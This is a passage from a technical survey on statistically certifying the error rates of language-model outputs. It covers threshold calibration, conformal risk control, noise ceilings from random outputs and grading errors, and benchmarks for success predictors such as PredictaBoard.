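which is the chance of k or fewer failures in m independent attempts that each fail with probability t. The user certifies the threshold if this probability is no more than a chosen limit δ, such as 0.05. A threshold that exceeds the tolerance then passes at most 5 per cent of the time, however bad the predictor is.

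With no failures, the condition is (1 − t)ᵐ ≤ δ, so m must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − t). The table gives the number of accepted items needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Error tolerance | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

These numbers count only accepted items. If the threshold accepts a fifth of inputs, certifying a 0.1 per cent error rate takes about 15,000 graded attempts, even if no accepted item fails. The numbers are also minimums. If a threshold's true risk is 0.5 per cent, there is only a 22 per cent chance of no failures among 299 accepted items, so a user with a 1 per cent tolerance should plan to collect more. Wrongly grading one success as a failure raises the requirement from 299 to 473.

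The ten-item example is far too small for this. One of its top six items is a failure, so the observed risk is 17 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk is 58 per cent.

### Trying several thresholds

Users rarely know the best threshold in advance, and each extra threshold they test is another chance for a bad one to pass. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing several hypotheses at once. For accepted errors, the procedure is:

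1. Fix a grid of thresholds before looking at the grades.
2. Count the accepted items and failures at each threshold, and calculate the binomial probability.
3. Either compare every probability with δ divided by the number of thresholds (the Bonferroni correction), or test the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from the strictest down, comparing each with the full δ and stopping at the first that doesn't pass.
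4. Use the lowest threshold that passed.

With either version of step 3, the probability that at least one passing threshold has an error rate above the tolerance is at most δ. The user can therefore choose any of the passing thresholds, even using the same data to decide.

The Bonferroni correction increases the number of accepted items required. With 20 thresholds and a tolerance of 1 per cent, a threshold with no failures needs 597 accepted items to pass instead of 299. Testing the thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first one that does not pass avoids this increase, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The order should start at a threshold likely to accept enough items, because a very strict one may accept too few to pass, which would end the procedure immediately.

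Another solution is to choose the threshold on one set of graded examples and certify it once on another. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared this with Bonferroni in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They translated a language model's answers to maths problems into Lean, a formal language in which software can check proofs, and accepted an answer only if the results passed three cutoffs, which could be set in 125 combinations. With a tolerance of 15 per cent and 151 calibration problems, Bonferroni certified no combination in any of 20 random splits of the data, while choosing the cutoffs on separate problems led to a certified combination in 12 of them.

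The small number of accepted answers explains most of this. With 125 combinations, Bonferroni requires at least 49 accepted answers with no failures, while a single test requires 19. The translator led to a proof on only 28 per cent of problems, or about 42 of the 151. With a better translator, which raised coverage to 79 per cent, certification succeeded in 17 of the 20 splits.

### High probability, averages and single inputs

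If δ is 0.05, Learn then Test guarantees that, in at least 95 per cent of calibration sets, the procedure either selects a threshold whose selective risk is within the tolerance or certifies no threshold.

*Conformal risk control* promises less. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider any loss that is at most B and never rises as a rule becomes more cautious. Given n calibration items, their method picks the least cautious rule for which

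n/(n + 1) × (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ t

The expected loss on the next input is then at most t. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, this expectation averages over calibration sets as well as inputs, so the rule from a particular calibration set may have an expected loss above t. One test used the method to keep the expected share of polyp pixels that an image model missed at or below 10 per cent. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the share missed exceeded 10 per cent in over 40 per cent of the splits, though some of the variation between splits came from the test images.

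A guarantee that holds on average needs less data than one that holds with high probability. It may suit a company that calibrates thresholds for hundreds of separate tasks and cares about total errors. The high-probability guarantee is more useful to a hospital that will rely on one threshold for a year.

Neither method limits the risk of an individual input. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that an average guarantee can hold even if all the errors fall in one group. For example, if a tenth of the accepted questions are about law, and the system fails on half of those and no others, selective risk is 5 per cent. Calibrating each group separately gives a guarantee for each group's average, though still not for any one question, and requires 59 accepted items from every group.

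### Which error rate a conformal guarantee covers

The share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong never rises as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control can limit it. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, do this for language models that solve maths problems within a fixed number of tokens. They state that this share differs from the error rate among submitted answers, and the difference can be large. In one test with a tolerance of 6.5 per cent, Qwen3-8B submitted wrong answers to 5.8 per cent of the problems and correct answers to 16.6 per cent, so it met the tolerance even though about 26 per cent of its submitted answers were wrong.

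The proof behind conformal risk control doesn't hold for selective risk, because selective risk can rise or fall as the threshold rises. The proof compares the real rule, fitted to n calibration items, with an imaginary rule fitted to those items and the new input together. The imaginary rule depends on all n + 1 items in the same way, so its expected loss on the new input is within the tolerance. The term B/(n + 1) allows for the worst possible loss on the new input, B, which makes the real rule at least as strict as the imaginary one. If a stricter rule never has a higher loss, the real rule's expected loss is within the tolerance too. But a stricter threshold can reject successes and keep failures, which raises selective risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when a loss can rise or fall as the threshold rises, their method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

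### A counterexample and its repair

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, tried to get round this with a method called Linear Expectation Constraints. They count 1 − t for each accepted failure, −t for each accepted success and 0 for each rejection. Selective risk is within the tolerance exactly when the expected value of this count is zero or less. Their rule picks the lowest threshold at which

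accepted failures ≤ t × (accepted items) − 1

For a tolerance of 5 per cent, 20 accepted items with no failures are enough, whereas the binomial test requires 59. The 20-item requirement comes with a proof that it keeps selective risk within the tolerance on average over calibration sets.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) later published a counterexample in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*. When inputs are ranked from highest score to lowest, the system succeeds on the first 10 per cent, fails on the next 10 per cent, succeeds on the next 40 per cent and fails on the last 40 per cent. As coverage increases, the true selective risk therefore rises, falls and rises again.

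| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True selective risk | 0% | 50% | 20% | 17% | 50% |

With 25 calibration items and a tolerance of 20 per cent, an exact calculation over every possible calibration set gives a selective risk of 20.8 per cent, a small excess that is enough to refute the theorem. The original proof assumes that the new input is still interchangeable with the calibration items after the rule has fitted its threshold to them. On three question-answering benchmarks, the original rule's error rate exceeded the tolerance in 21 of 60 settings. The excess was clearly larger than the variation between random splits of the data in only four of those settings.

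The repaired method, SC-LEC, first uses separate data to certify a cautious threshold and its safety margin, which is coverage × (t − selective risk). The final calibration can then lower the threshold, but only past a limited number of further calibration items. In the less conservative of its two versions, that number h has to satisfy roughly

h × (1 − t) ≤ (n + 1) × margin

so that the margin would cover the cost even if every extra accepted input failed. With 1,000 calibration items, a tolerance of 20 per cent and a margin of 0.08, the threshold can move past about 100 more items.

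For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, this raised coverage from 67.3 to 77.5 per cent, with an error rate of 7.8 per cent against a tolerance of 20 per cent. It added little on TriviaQA, where the certified margins were small. Learn then Test accepted more answers than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 settings. Its guarantee also applies to the chosen threshold itself, whereas SC-LEC's is an average over the final calibration sets. Learn then Test is therefore the better default when answers are simply right or wrong.

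Other repairs also have drawbacks. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a method that replaces each item's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. This restores the finite-sample guarantee, but when applied to the count above, the method rejects everything, because an accepted success counts as 0 instead of −t and nothing can offset the correction for the new input. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) applies the same idea to the average loss instead of to each item. Its method accepts a useful share of answers, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data.

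*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bounds how much the fitted rule changes when one item is left out, and allows the expected loss to exceed the target by a corresponding amount. Under the linear count, the excess in selective risk can be as large as the excess in expected loss divided by coverage, so at 10 per cent coverage an excess of 0.01 in expected loss can raise selective risk 10 percentage points above the target.

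### The rejection floor

Some tolerances are out of reach however much data the user has. Even with a perfect ranking, coverage can't exceed the system's accuracy divided by 1 − t, because there are only so many successes to accept. If the overall error rate is μ, accuracy is 1 − μ, so

share rejected ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/(1 − t) = (μ − t)/(1 − t)

A system that is 75 per cent accurate has to reject at least 0.20/0.95, or 21 per cent, of inputs to keep the error rate on accepted inputs within a tolerance of 5 per cent. The minimum rises only to 24 per cent for a tolerance of 1 per cent, and to 25 per cent for a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. But tightening the tolerance from 5 to 0.1 per cent requires about fifty times as much data.

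Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied how often certification succeeds across 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and tolerance. The study used six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, with tolerances of 5 to 20 per cent and δ = 0.1. The simplest statistical bound certified 51 combinations and the most powerful certified 80, or 11 per cent. On the test data, the error rate stayed within the tolerance at every certified threshold. Over five random splits, it exceeded the tolerance for one of the 409 certificates from the most powerful bound.

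The floor on rejections accounts for much of the low success rate. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, the models failed 80 per cent of the time on average, so a tolerance of 10 per cent would require rejecting at least 78 per cent of inputs. On a task of extracting data into a fixed format, the average error rate was 3 per cent, and the certified thresholds rejected nothing. Larger models had lower floors because they failed less often. On one set of news articles, the floor at a 10 per cent tolerance was 36 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 16 per cent for one with 72 billion.

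The choice of bound also affects how many accepted items are needed. Kotte's simplest bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which also works for partial-credit grades but ignores how rare failures are. At 95 per cent confidence with no failures, it requires 738 accepted items for a tolerance of 5 per cent and 18,445 for 1 per cent, whereas the exact binomial test requires 59 and 299. There is little reason to use the Hoeffding bound when outcomes are 0 or 1.

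### What a better predictor changes

Learn then Test is valid for any score that the user fixes in advance, even a random one, but a poor score gives low coverage. The table shows the highest coverage a user could reach with unlimited data. It assumes that the system is 75 per cent accurate, that the tolerance is 5 per cent, and that the scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with equal variance.

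| AUROC | Largest coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 58% |
| 1.00 | 79% |

A better predictor also reduces the number of graded attempts needed for certification. Collecting 59 accepted items takes about 1,900 graded attempts at 3 per cent coverage and about 100 at 58 per cent. The user would need to accept fewer inputs than the table indicates, because a threshold whose true risk is exactly 5 per cent will rarely pass the test.

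Small improvements in ranking may not be enough to obtain a guarantee. Kotte combined several confidence scores into one, which raised AUROC by an average of 0.004 but never made it possible to certify a combination of model, dataset and tolerance that couldn't be certified with a single score. The best general-purpose score was the agreement between repeated answers, with an average AUROC of about 0.8 on factual questions and 0.6 on multiple-choice science questions.

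### What the guarantees assume

The binomial test assumes that the graded attempts and future inputs are independent draws from the same population. Conformal methods need only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration items and the new input is equally likely. In both cases the system, the predictor and the grading method have to stay fixed. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent items, so Chen and Li calibrate with one attempt per problem. The guarantee applies to recorded outcomes, so if the grader passes wrong answers, the true error rate can be above the tolerance.

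The guarantee also covers only the accepted outputs. In a routing test of SC-LEC, a smaller Qwen2.5 model kept the questions it was confident about and passed the other 33 per cent to a larger one. The error rate was 8.0 per cent on the answers the smaller model kept, but 16.1 per cent over all questions.

### When the inputs change

Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, with a tolerance of 10 per cent. Selective risk exceeded the tolerance in 14 of 16 transfers. This was a severe test, because the systems failed on 40 to 84 per cent of the new inputs. To meet the tolerance, any rule would have had to reject at least 33 to 82 per cent of them, depending on the transfer. The test shows that a certificate doesn't carry over to much harder data, but it provides little evidence about small changes.

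If the mix of inputs changes but the system's chance of success on each kind of input stays the same, the user can reweight the calibration data to match the new mix. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of medical scans, where infants make up half of the calibration set but 5 per cent of the scans in practice. Weighting 1,000 calibration scans to match leaves about as much information as 550 unweighted ones. The exact binomial test doesn't work with weighted counts, but the user could instead keep all 500 adult scans and about 26 randomly chosen infant scans, then apply the test as usual.

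For gradual drift, the same text recommends giving recent examples more weight. It also bounds how much drift can raise the error rate of *prediction sets*, which list several possible answers. If every calibration example comes from a distribution that differs from the current one by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the set omits the right answer can rise from 10 per cent to at most 20 per cent. Users rarely know how large the difference is, so the bound is more useful as a reason to recalibrate often than as a guarantee.

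Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as new grades arrive. Kotte tried one at seven step sizes, and at each step size it exceeded the tolerance in 14 of the 16 transfers. However, the paper's printed update rule raises the threshold when errors are low and lowers it when they are high. The threshold should move the other way when high scores are accepted, so the comparison may be unfair to adaptive methods.

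A monitor given the grade of every input, including rejected ones, never exceeded the tolerance in the same 16 transfers. On easier data it accepted 65 to 97 per cent of inputs. Kotte also proved that, when inputs can change arbitrarily, no method that receives grades only for accepted inputs can guarantee staying within the tolerance unless it accepts nothing. An organisation that expects its inputs to change therefore has to keep grading some of those it rejects.

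The most dependable response is to recalibrate on new graded examples. Chen and Li reset the threshold for Qwen3-8B using graded problems from the harder of their two maths benchmarks, which cut wrong submissions on that benchmark from 30.3 to 5.8 per cent of problems without retraining the model. A few dozen new examples are enough for a rough estimate of the error rate, and therefore of the rejection floor, before the user collects a full calibration set.

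## Noisy grading and random outputs as ceilings

A predictor that output every input's true chance of success would still not get a perfect score, because the system may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and the grader may record the wrong outcome. These two sources of noise set a *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach (a minimum for the Brier score, where lower is better). An AUROC of 0.80 is mediocre if the ceiling is 1, but nearly as good as possible if the ceiling is 0.83.

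### Random outputs

Suppose a predictor gives each input its true success probability p, and the grader makes no mistakes. The expected squared error on that input is p(1 − p), so

best expected Brier score = average of p(1 − p)

The best AUROC comes from ranking inputs by p. If p and p′ belong to two inputs picked at random, and μ is the average success probability, then

best AUROC = ½ + E|p − p′| / (4μ(1 − μ))

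If p is above p′, the two inputs give a correctly ordered pair with probability p(1 − p′) and a wrongly ordered one with probability p′(1 − p). The difference is p − p′, so the AUROC depends on how far apart the inputs' chances of success are.

If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible Brier score is 1/6 and the best possible AUROC is 5/6. Always predicting the base rate of one half gives a Brier score of 1/4, so even a perfect predictor has a Brier skill score of only 1/3. For the two Django tasks, the best possible Brier score is 0.09 and the best possible AUROC is 0.90. The predictor that knew only the task already achieved both.

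These formulas apply to predictors that run before the system does. A predictor that reads the finished answer can score above the ceilings they give if it can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Wang (2025) used about 1,000 answers to each question in the maths benchmark MATH500 to measure how random language models' results are (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*). When Wang compared pairs of models on this benchmark, random outputs typically added more than twice as much standard error to the difference in accuracy as the choice of questions did. For two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, random outputs added about six times as much.

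Wang also found that for a system with accuracy a, the success rates p of individual questions roughly follow a Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution, so most are near 0 or 1. The best possible Brier score, the average of p(1 − p), is then a(1 − a)/2, which is half the score for predicting the base rate. The best Brier skill score is therefore 0.5 at any accuracy, while the best AUROC rises with accuracy.

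| Accuracy | Best Brier score | Best Brier skill score | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.094 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.96 |

The fit is only approximate, and the ceiling changes with the system's settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, random outputs caused more noise than the choice of questions did at a sampling temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. A ceiling measured at one temperature shouldn't be applied to another.

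### Estimating the ceiling from repeated attempts

If a system succeeds on s of K attempts at an input, the obvious estimate of p(1 − p) uses the observed success rate s/K. On average this is too low by a factor of (K − 1)/K, because the observed rate fits the attempts it came from better than the true rate does. The unbiased estimate is

s(K − s) / (K(K − 1))

An evaluator can also predict each attempt from the success rate of the other attempts on the same input, as the difficulty oracle for agent runs does. This makes the Brier score too high by a factor of K/(K − 1) on average. If the true minimum is 0.10 and there are five attempts per input, the two uncorrected methods give 0.08 and 0.125 on average.

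Adding more questions doesn't remove this bias. In one of Wang's tests, with five answers per question and 2,000 resampled questions, an uncorrected estimate of how much two models' success rates differed from question to question was still off by about 70 per cent. Wang also advises against measuring randomness by running the whole benchmark several times and comparing the overall scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times that of one based on individual questions.

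The AUROC ceiling is harder to estimate. Suppose the system has a 0.5 probability of success on every input, so no predictor can do better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. With five attempts per input, the system will succeed every time on some inputs and only once on others. Treating these observed rates as the true probabilities gives a ceiling of about 0.75, and the estimate is still about 0.63 with 20 attempts. An evaluator can reduce this bias by fitting a distribution to the success counts and calculating the ceiling from that. Ranking the inputs by half of the attempts and scoring the ranking on the other half gives an estimate that errs on the low side.

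Some researchers estimate a ceiling on how strongly a predictor can correlate with results averaged over several runs. They split the runs into halves, measure the correlation r between the halves' results, and calculate the reliability of the full average, R = 2r/(1 + r). No predictor that works in advance can be expected to have a correlation above √R with that average. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) applies this method to predicting which problems a model will get better at during further training, and finds a ceiling of about 0.9 across independent training runs.

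A ceiling also depends on which problems are in the test. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates a related limit on how much repeated runs can improve the precision of a coding score. For Gemini 3 Flash, the estimate was 1.71 on all 99 problems, but it ranged from 1.44 to 2.24 on random sets of 50, excluding the most extreme tenth of estimates. The median across 14 systems varied much less.

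Repeated attempts can also reduce the noise in the score. If the evaluator compares each prediction with the success rate over K attempts instead of with a single outcome, a perfect predictor's expected squared error falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/K. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) scores predictions against success rates from ten answers. Its method's Brier score was more than 13 times this minimum on every dataset, so nearly all of the error came from the predictions. Brier scores computed against success rates aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores.

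### Random grading errors

Suppose next that the grader reverses each outcome with probability e, regardless of the input, the answer or the prediction. Some recorded successes are then really failures, and some recorded failures are really successes. Let v₁ be the share of recorded successes that are real and v₀ the share of recorded failures that are real. Then

measured AUROC = ½ + (true AUROC − ½)(v₁ + v₀ − 1)

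A pair is scored correctly if both its grades are correct, and its score is reversed if both are wrong. If only one grade is wrong, the pair actually contains two successes or two failures, which the predictor orders no better than chance.

If successes and failures are equally common, v₁ and v₀ are both 1 − e, and the formula becomes

measured AUROC = (true AUROC)(1 − 2e) + e

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) derived this version in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. It is far too optimistic for accurate systems, as the measured AUROC of a perfect ranking shows.

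| Inputs on which the system really succeeds | 1% of grades wrong | 5% of grades wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In the last row, 10 of every 1,000 attempts really fail. With 5 per cent of grades wrong, about 9.5 of these are recorded as failures, along with about 49.5 successes. A perfect predictor gives those mislabelled successes the same high scores as the other successes, so it looks barely better than chance.

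The Brier score changes too, because a proper score rewards predicting the recorded grade, not the real outcome. An input with success probability p gets a recorded success with probability p(1 − 2e) + e, which always lies between e and 1 − e. The best expected Brier score becomes

e(1 − e) + (1 − 2e)² × (average of p(1 − p))

If 5 per cent of grades are wrong, the best achievable expected Brier score is 0.0475, even for a deterministic system. A predictor that correctly gives an input a 0.999 chance of success will appear overconfident, because such inputs are graded as successes only about 95 per cent of the time. Recalibrating on these grades would make its probabilities worse estimates of actual success.

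For selective risk, if r is the true error rate among accepted inputs,

measured risk = r(1 − 2e) + e

If 5 per cent of grades are wrong, a true risk of 1 per cent appears as 5.9 per cent, and a true risk of zero appears as 5 per cent. No amount of data from that grader would show that a predictor meets a 1 per cent tolerance. The evaluator could solve the equation for r, but would need to know e very precisely. If the measured risk is 5.9 per cent and e is somewhere between 4 and 6 per cent, the true risk could be anywhere from zero to 2.1 per cent.

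Real graders often make one kind of mistake more than the other. If a grader never fails a right answer but passes 20 per cent of wrong ones, a true risk of 1.25 per cent is measured as 1 per cent. Passing wrong answers is the more dangerous mistake for a cautious user, because it makes the measured risk too low.

### Does random error favour any predictor?

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe AUROC under random grading errors as "noisy but unbiased", whereas Ielanskyi and colleagues call it biased. The mathematics in the two papers agrees. Santilli and colleagues' derivation shows that such errors bias AUROC by pulling it towards 0.5. But the errors shrink every predictor's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, so the expected order of the predictors stays the same as long as v₁ + v₀ is above 1.

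Grading errors can still make the ranking of predictors wrong on a particular test set. If 90 per cent of outputs are real successes and 5 per cent of grades are wrong, a true AUROC difference of 0.05 shrinks to 0.034, so it takes more data to detect. The wrong grades may also, by chance, lower one predictor's score more than another's. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) added unbiased random noise to correctness labels in a simulation and found that the order of several confidence measures changed as the noise grew.

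### Errors that depend on the same things as the predictions

Random grading errors are easier to handle than systematic ones. If the grader's mistakes depend on something that also affects the predictions, they can consistently favour some predictors, and more data won't fix this.

Suppose a system gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and half of each are long. The grader marks every long answer wrong, so the only recorded successes are the 50 short right answers. A predictor that scores all short answers equally and above all long ones has a true AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Against the recorded grades it gets 0.83, because it ranks each recorded success above the 100 long answers and ties it with the 50 short wrong ones. A perfect predictor also gets 0.83, because it ranks each recorded success above the 100 wrong answers but ties it with the 50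 long right ones.

Some widely used graders have this kind of bias. ROUGE-L, for example, scores an answer by the words it shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Its usual version penalises extra words, so a right answer in a full sentence can fail against a one-word reference. Many confidence scores also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer, for instance, is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it tends to be lower for longer answers.

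Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven graders, using four language models and four question-answering datasets. Measures based only on answer length did about as well as serious methods under graders that compare words or text embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. To see which graders to trust, they had four people rate each of 450 answers. The language-model judges agreed best with these raters, while most of the word-matching and embedding graders agreed poorly.

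Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how far a researcher could exploit the choice of grader. They compared how often each confidence measure ranked in the top three under an average of several language-model judges and under whichever grader gave it the best results.

| Confidence measure | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
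| Perplexity (average uncertainty per token) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Changing the grader's settings can change how measures rank. On one conversational dataset, Liu and colleagues varied only the similarity score at which an answer counted as right, and one measure moved between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

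Language-model judges may share other biases with predictors, and these are harder to find than a length bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that a model used as both judge and predictor may make the same mistakes in both roles. If it has learned a false statement, it could give high confidence to an answer that repeats the statement and then grade that answer as correct.

Response length can be a real signal of success. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, graded maths answers by exact match, which doesn't depend on response length. On a set of 500 problems, length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 for eight models, probably because harder problems lead to longer responses. Reporting a length-only baseline, as Althoubi recommends, shows how much a more complex predictor adds.

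### Lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a system can be right by luck, and nothing in its own output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Althoubi derived a ceiling for this case. Let a be the system's accuracy and c the chance of guessing right, such as 0.25 with four options. If the system knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest at random, then a = K + (1 − K)c, so

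K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Of the right answers, a share K/a come from knowledge, and a confidence measure could rank all of these above every wrong answer. It can only rank the lucky guesses at chance, so

best AUROC = K/a + ½(1 − K/a) = ½ + K/(2a)

This is the formula for random outputs when every input has a success probability of either 1 or c.

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6 per cent of the questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly, counting only responses that chose one of the four options. By the formula, it answered 18 per cent of the questions without guessing, and 53 per cent of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Its AUROC ceiling was therefore 0.735. The test measured confidence by the agreement between repeated answers, which had an AUROC of 0.605. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question and on which the models were more accurate, the ceilings were all between 0.980 and 0.992. For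 all eight models on both benchmarks, the observed AUROC was at least 0.094 below the ceiling.

Althoubi argues that the knows-or-guesses assumption is safe because partial knowledge would only lower the ceiling. That is true if the system does at least as well as chance on every question. But a system with a firm misconception does worse than chance on the questions it affects, and a predictor that recognised those questions could exceed the formula's ceiling. In the extreme case, a system that always gets the same 38.6 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong has a ceiling of 1. Althoubi's main finding is that reasoning makes models more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, so the assumption is doubtful for reasoning models. The ceiling also doesn't apply to a predictor with outside knowledge, such as a stronger model that can work out the answer itself.

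### Wrong reference answers

A grader that compares answers with a reference can be no better than the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 questions in TriviaQA, a common general-knowledge dataset, on which their judges disagreed most. Most of the 15 had obvious labelling problems:

- A question about a Canadian-born actor had "Sutherland" as its answer, but the accepted alternatives were names for the Scottish county.
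- A question asked who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year", without giving the year.
- The answer to a question about kinds of wild cat was "(Wild) at".

They chose these questions because of the disagreement, so the result shows which kinds of error exist but not how common those errors are in the whole dataset.

A few such errors matter a lot when the system is accurate. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time, and wrong references make the grader mark 2 per cent of its right answers wrong. About two-thirds of the recorded failures are then false, and a perfect ranking has a measured AUROC of 0.67. Like the mislabelled photographs in the comparison of AURC and AUGRC, these false failures may get very high scores, so they distort AURC and coverage at a strict tolerance most.

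Repeated attempts don't reveal this problem. If the system gives the right answer ten times and the grader marks it wrong ten times, the input looks like one on which the system always fails. Estimating a ceiling from those attempts means treating the grading error as a real and perfectly predictable failure.

### Reducing grading noise

For tasks that software can check, the best remedy is to avoid judgement. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend code with unit tests and writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. Exact checking doesn't remove all bias, though. Althoubi's grader counted a response as wrong if it matched none of the options offered, which happened to about 5 per cent of Gemma-3-12B's responses on MMLU-Pro. Those responses were generally longer than the rest, so some length bias returned. Reporting the share of responses that the grader couldn't match to an option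 would reveal this problem.

Liu and colleagues instead put each option from a multiple-choice question into the prompt as if the model had written it as a free-form answer, then test whether a confidence measure scores the right option above the wrong ones. This removes the need for automatic grading, for which they cite accuracies as low as 85 per cent on popular datasets. But the model didn't write the options, and language models are more confident in their own answers than in a user's, so a measure that does well on this test still needs checking on the model's own outputs.

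If grading requires a judge, it is better to use several than one. Ielanskyi and colleagues calculate AUROC separately with each judge's grades and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. However, grading errors still push the averaged AUROC towards 0.5, and any bias that all the judges share remains. Combining the judges' grades before calculating the AUROC can reduce the errors. If three judges each make independent mistakes 5 per cent of the time, their majority is wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. In practice, judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain will be smaller.

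Human audits can catch shared errors, and they are most useful where the predictor and the grader disagree. Suppose a user accepts 1,000 inputs with a true risk of 1 per cent, and 5 per cent of the grades are wrong. The grader would record about 59 failures, and checking them by hand would show that about 50 were really successes. The auditor also has to check a random sample of the recorded successes, because correcting only the recorded failures can only make the system look better. Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded successes are wrong, so a strict tolerance still requires a lot of careful grading.

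The auditors need to be able to question the reference answer. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to compare each answer with the reference and not to use their own knowledge. That is a sensible way to test a grader, but it can't reveal a wrong reference.

### Scores relative to the ceiling

Once an evaluator has a reasonable estimate of the ceiling, they can report how much of the possible improvement over chance the predictor achieves:

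(AUROC − ½) / (best AUROC − ½)

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, the measure's AUROC was 0.105 above chance, out of a possible 0.235, or 45 per cent of the possible improvement. On MMLU-Pro, the same measure had an AUROC of 0.867 against a ceiling of 0.980, which is 76 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. Lucky guesses therefore explain part of the difference between the two benchmarks, but not all of it. For the Brier score, the equivalent is the improvement over predicting the base rate, divided by the largest possible improvement.

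These ratios are only as accurate as the estimated ceiling. Estimating the ceiling from success rates observed over too few attempts makes it look higher than it is, so a good predictor can seem to have room for improvement that doesn't exist. Reports that use these ratios should show the original score, the number of attempts per input and the estimated grading error rate next to them.

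## Benchmarks that score success predictors

A predictor's score depends on the systems, questions and grader used to test it, so results from two papers rarely show which predictor is better. A benchmark for predictors gives everyone the same recorded outcomes to predict. PredictaBoard, published in 2025, ranks pairs of a system and a predictor, while a competition at the NeurIPS 2026 machine learning conference ranks predictors alone.

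### How PredictaBoard works

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected question-by-question results for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They randomly split its 11,383 questions into fixed sets for training, choosing and testing predictors. A second test uses 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard to measure how well a predictor trained on a model's MMLU-Pro results predicts the same model's results on unfamiliar tasks. This test covers only 38 of the models because no BIG-Bench Hard results were available for the three versions of GPT-4o.

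PredictaBoard comes with 12 simple predictors for each of its 41 models, which makes 492 model-predictor pairs. Each predictor converts the text of a question into numbers in one of four ways, such as counting short sequences of words or using an OpenAI embedding model. It feeds those numbers to one of three classifiers: two versions of logistic regression, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. PredictaBoard already includes the models' outcomes, so a researcher can test a new predictor without running the models.

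PredictaBoard does not let predictors read the model's answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to exclude any indirect use of the correct answers, and they worry that a model could write a persuasive wrong answer that fools the predictor. A user also saves money by rejecting an input before running the model on it. The rule allows probes, which use the model's internal activations as it processes the prompt, but excludes methods that compare several sampled answers. Someone who plans to run the model anyway could therefore do better than PredictaBoard's results suggest.

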